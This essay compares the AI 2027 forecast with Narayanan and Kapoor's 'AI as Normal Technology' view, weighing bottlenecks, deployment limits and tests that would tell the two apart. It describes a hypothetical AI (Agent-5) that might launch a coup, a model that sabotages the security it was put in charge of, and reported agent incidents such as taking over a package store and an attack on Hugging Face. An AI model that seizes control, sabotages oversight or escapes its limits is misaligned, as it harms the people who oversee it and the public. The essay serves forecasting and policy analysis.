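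Some of these bottlenecks slow AI development, and *AI 2027* includes them. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments and extra coding helps less and less. Even in June, removing the remaining human researchers would halve the speed of research.

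Others slow deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it. A cleverer model alone would not have fixed that. *AI 2027* also includes such delays. In late 2026, bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's adoption of OpenBrain's models, and in 2028 drug regulators slow even superintelligence.

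The AI Futures Project therefore accepts that outside limits exist but doubts that they would last. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting models will make calculations about what AI cannot do "moot". In *AI 2027*, people lift most of the limits themselves, by creating economic zones with few regulations and putting AI in charge of weapons, because the system is useful and they fear a rival. If they refused, a sufficiently capable system might be able to take power, and the project thinks Agent-5 could plausibly have launched a coup by December 2027.

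Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model can't repeal a regulation by rewriting its own code. Such limits are outside the system, but they last only as long as people choose to keep them, and a better model gives people more reason to drop them. At each stage of *AI 2027*, the people in charge of a limit gain something by relaxing it, such as faster research or a lead over China.

The prediction that a self-improving system would make every obstacle "moot" assumes that enough intelligence can substitute for access. In AI 2027, nearly all of the improvement in OpenBrain's agents during the first nine months of 2027 is in AI research, which gives them no direct experience of running an army or a factory. The scenario gives Agent-5 those skills by assuming that it learns quickly. It also assumes that nearly everyone with authority responds to the same fear of China in the same way. Fewer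 officials might have done so if a third company or an allied government had been able to check Agent-5's claims.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, and they consider scenario forecasting meaningful only within the worldview behind *AI 2027*. But they also stress that human and political choices make radically different futures possible, including the one in *AI 2027*. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether people would make those choices, and partly about how long they would still be able to choose.

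### What evidence would separate the two sides

One test is whether AI speeds up AI research as much as the scenario requires. *AI 2027* has graded its own forecasts. The blog Second Thoughts reports that events had moved about 65% as fast as predicted, but that AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of the predicted amount. This is a serious shortfall, because everything in the scenario after the beginning of 2027 depends on that boost.

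METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, which is more favourable to *AI 2027*. In the scenario, about half of all progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would therefore raise the overall pace by about half, and tripling it would roughly double the overall pace. OpenBrain reaches that tripling in January 2027. On this rough comparison, Anthropic is close to the scenario's schedule. But METR's estimate was much lower when it included other companies' models, and the estimate and the grading may cover different months.

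The pace of progress after that would be more informative. In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as normal by June 2027 and about 50 times by September. If agents did nearly all of a company's coding for a year and its progress stayed at about twice the normal rate, the limits on building AI would look strong. If progress kept accelerating, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would face its hardest test, although only effects outside the company could refute their claim about deployment.

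To look for such effects, they plan to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents are capable enough to transform particular fields. If agents passed that threshold in a field and little changed for years, outside barriers would be the reason. If change followed within months, the barriers would look weak. This would work well for released models, but a public leaderboard can't include a model that its developer won't let outsiders test.

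For internal use, a better test is how much authority developers give their models and how they respond to warnings. *AI 2027* requires a company to put its most capable model in charge of its own security and then keep using it after staff report signs of sabotage. So far the record is mixed. Anthropic let Mythos Preview do security work but not manage access controls. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July 2026 after agents had taken over its package store, but halted all use of the research model after the attack on Hugging Face. A company might find such a halt much harder if the model were doing most of its research and a rival were two months behind.

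Competition between developers could lower or raise the risk. The AI Futures Project's later scenario gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind, which the group considers closer to how the industry looked at the start of 2026. With more than one leading company, it would be harder for a single system to gain control unnoticed. But each company would have less time to investigate a warning before losing its lead.

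The two teams agree on some precautions. In November 2025, they published a joint statement in Asterisk Magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to an AI-generated abstract of the statement, they want to prevent AI from controlling critical systems autonomously and to prevent unmonitored self-improvement. The first precaution would stop Agent-5 from gaining control of weapons in 2028. The second would apply to OpenBrain's research more than a year earlier.

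They disagree more about how far to restrict development. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on deployment and worry less about the speed of progress. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan's central measure as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Such a ban would have to apply to work inside AI developers, because in both scenarios the system becomes dangerous before the public can use it.
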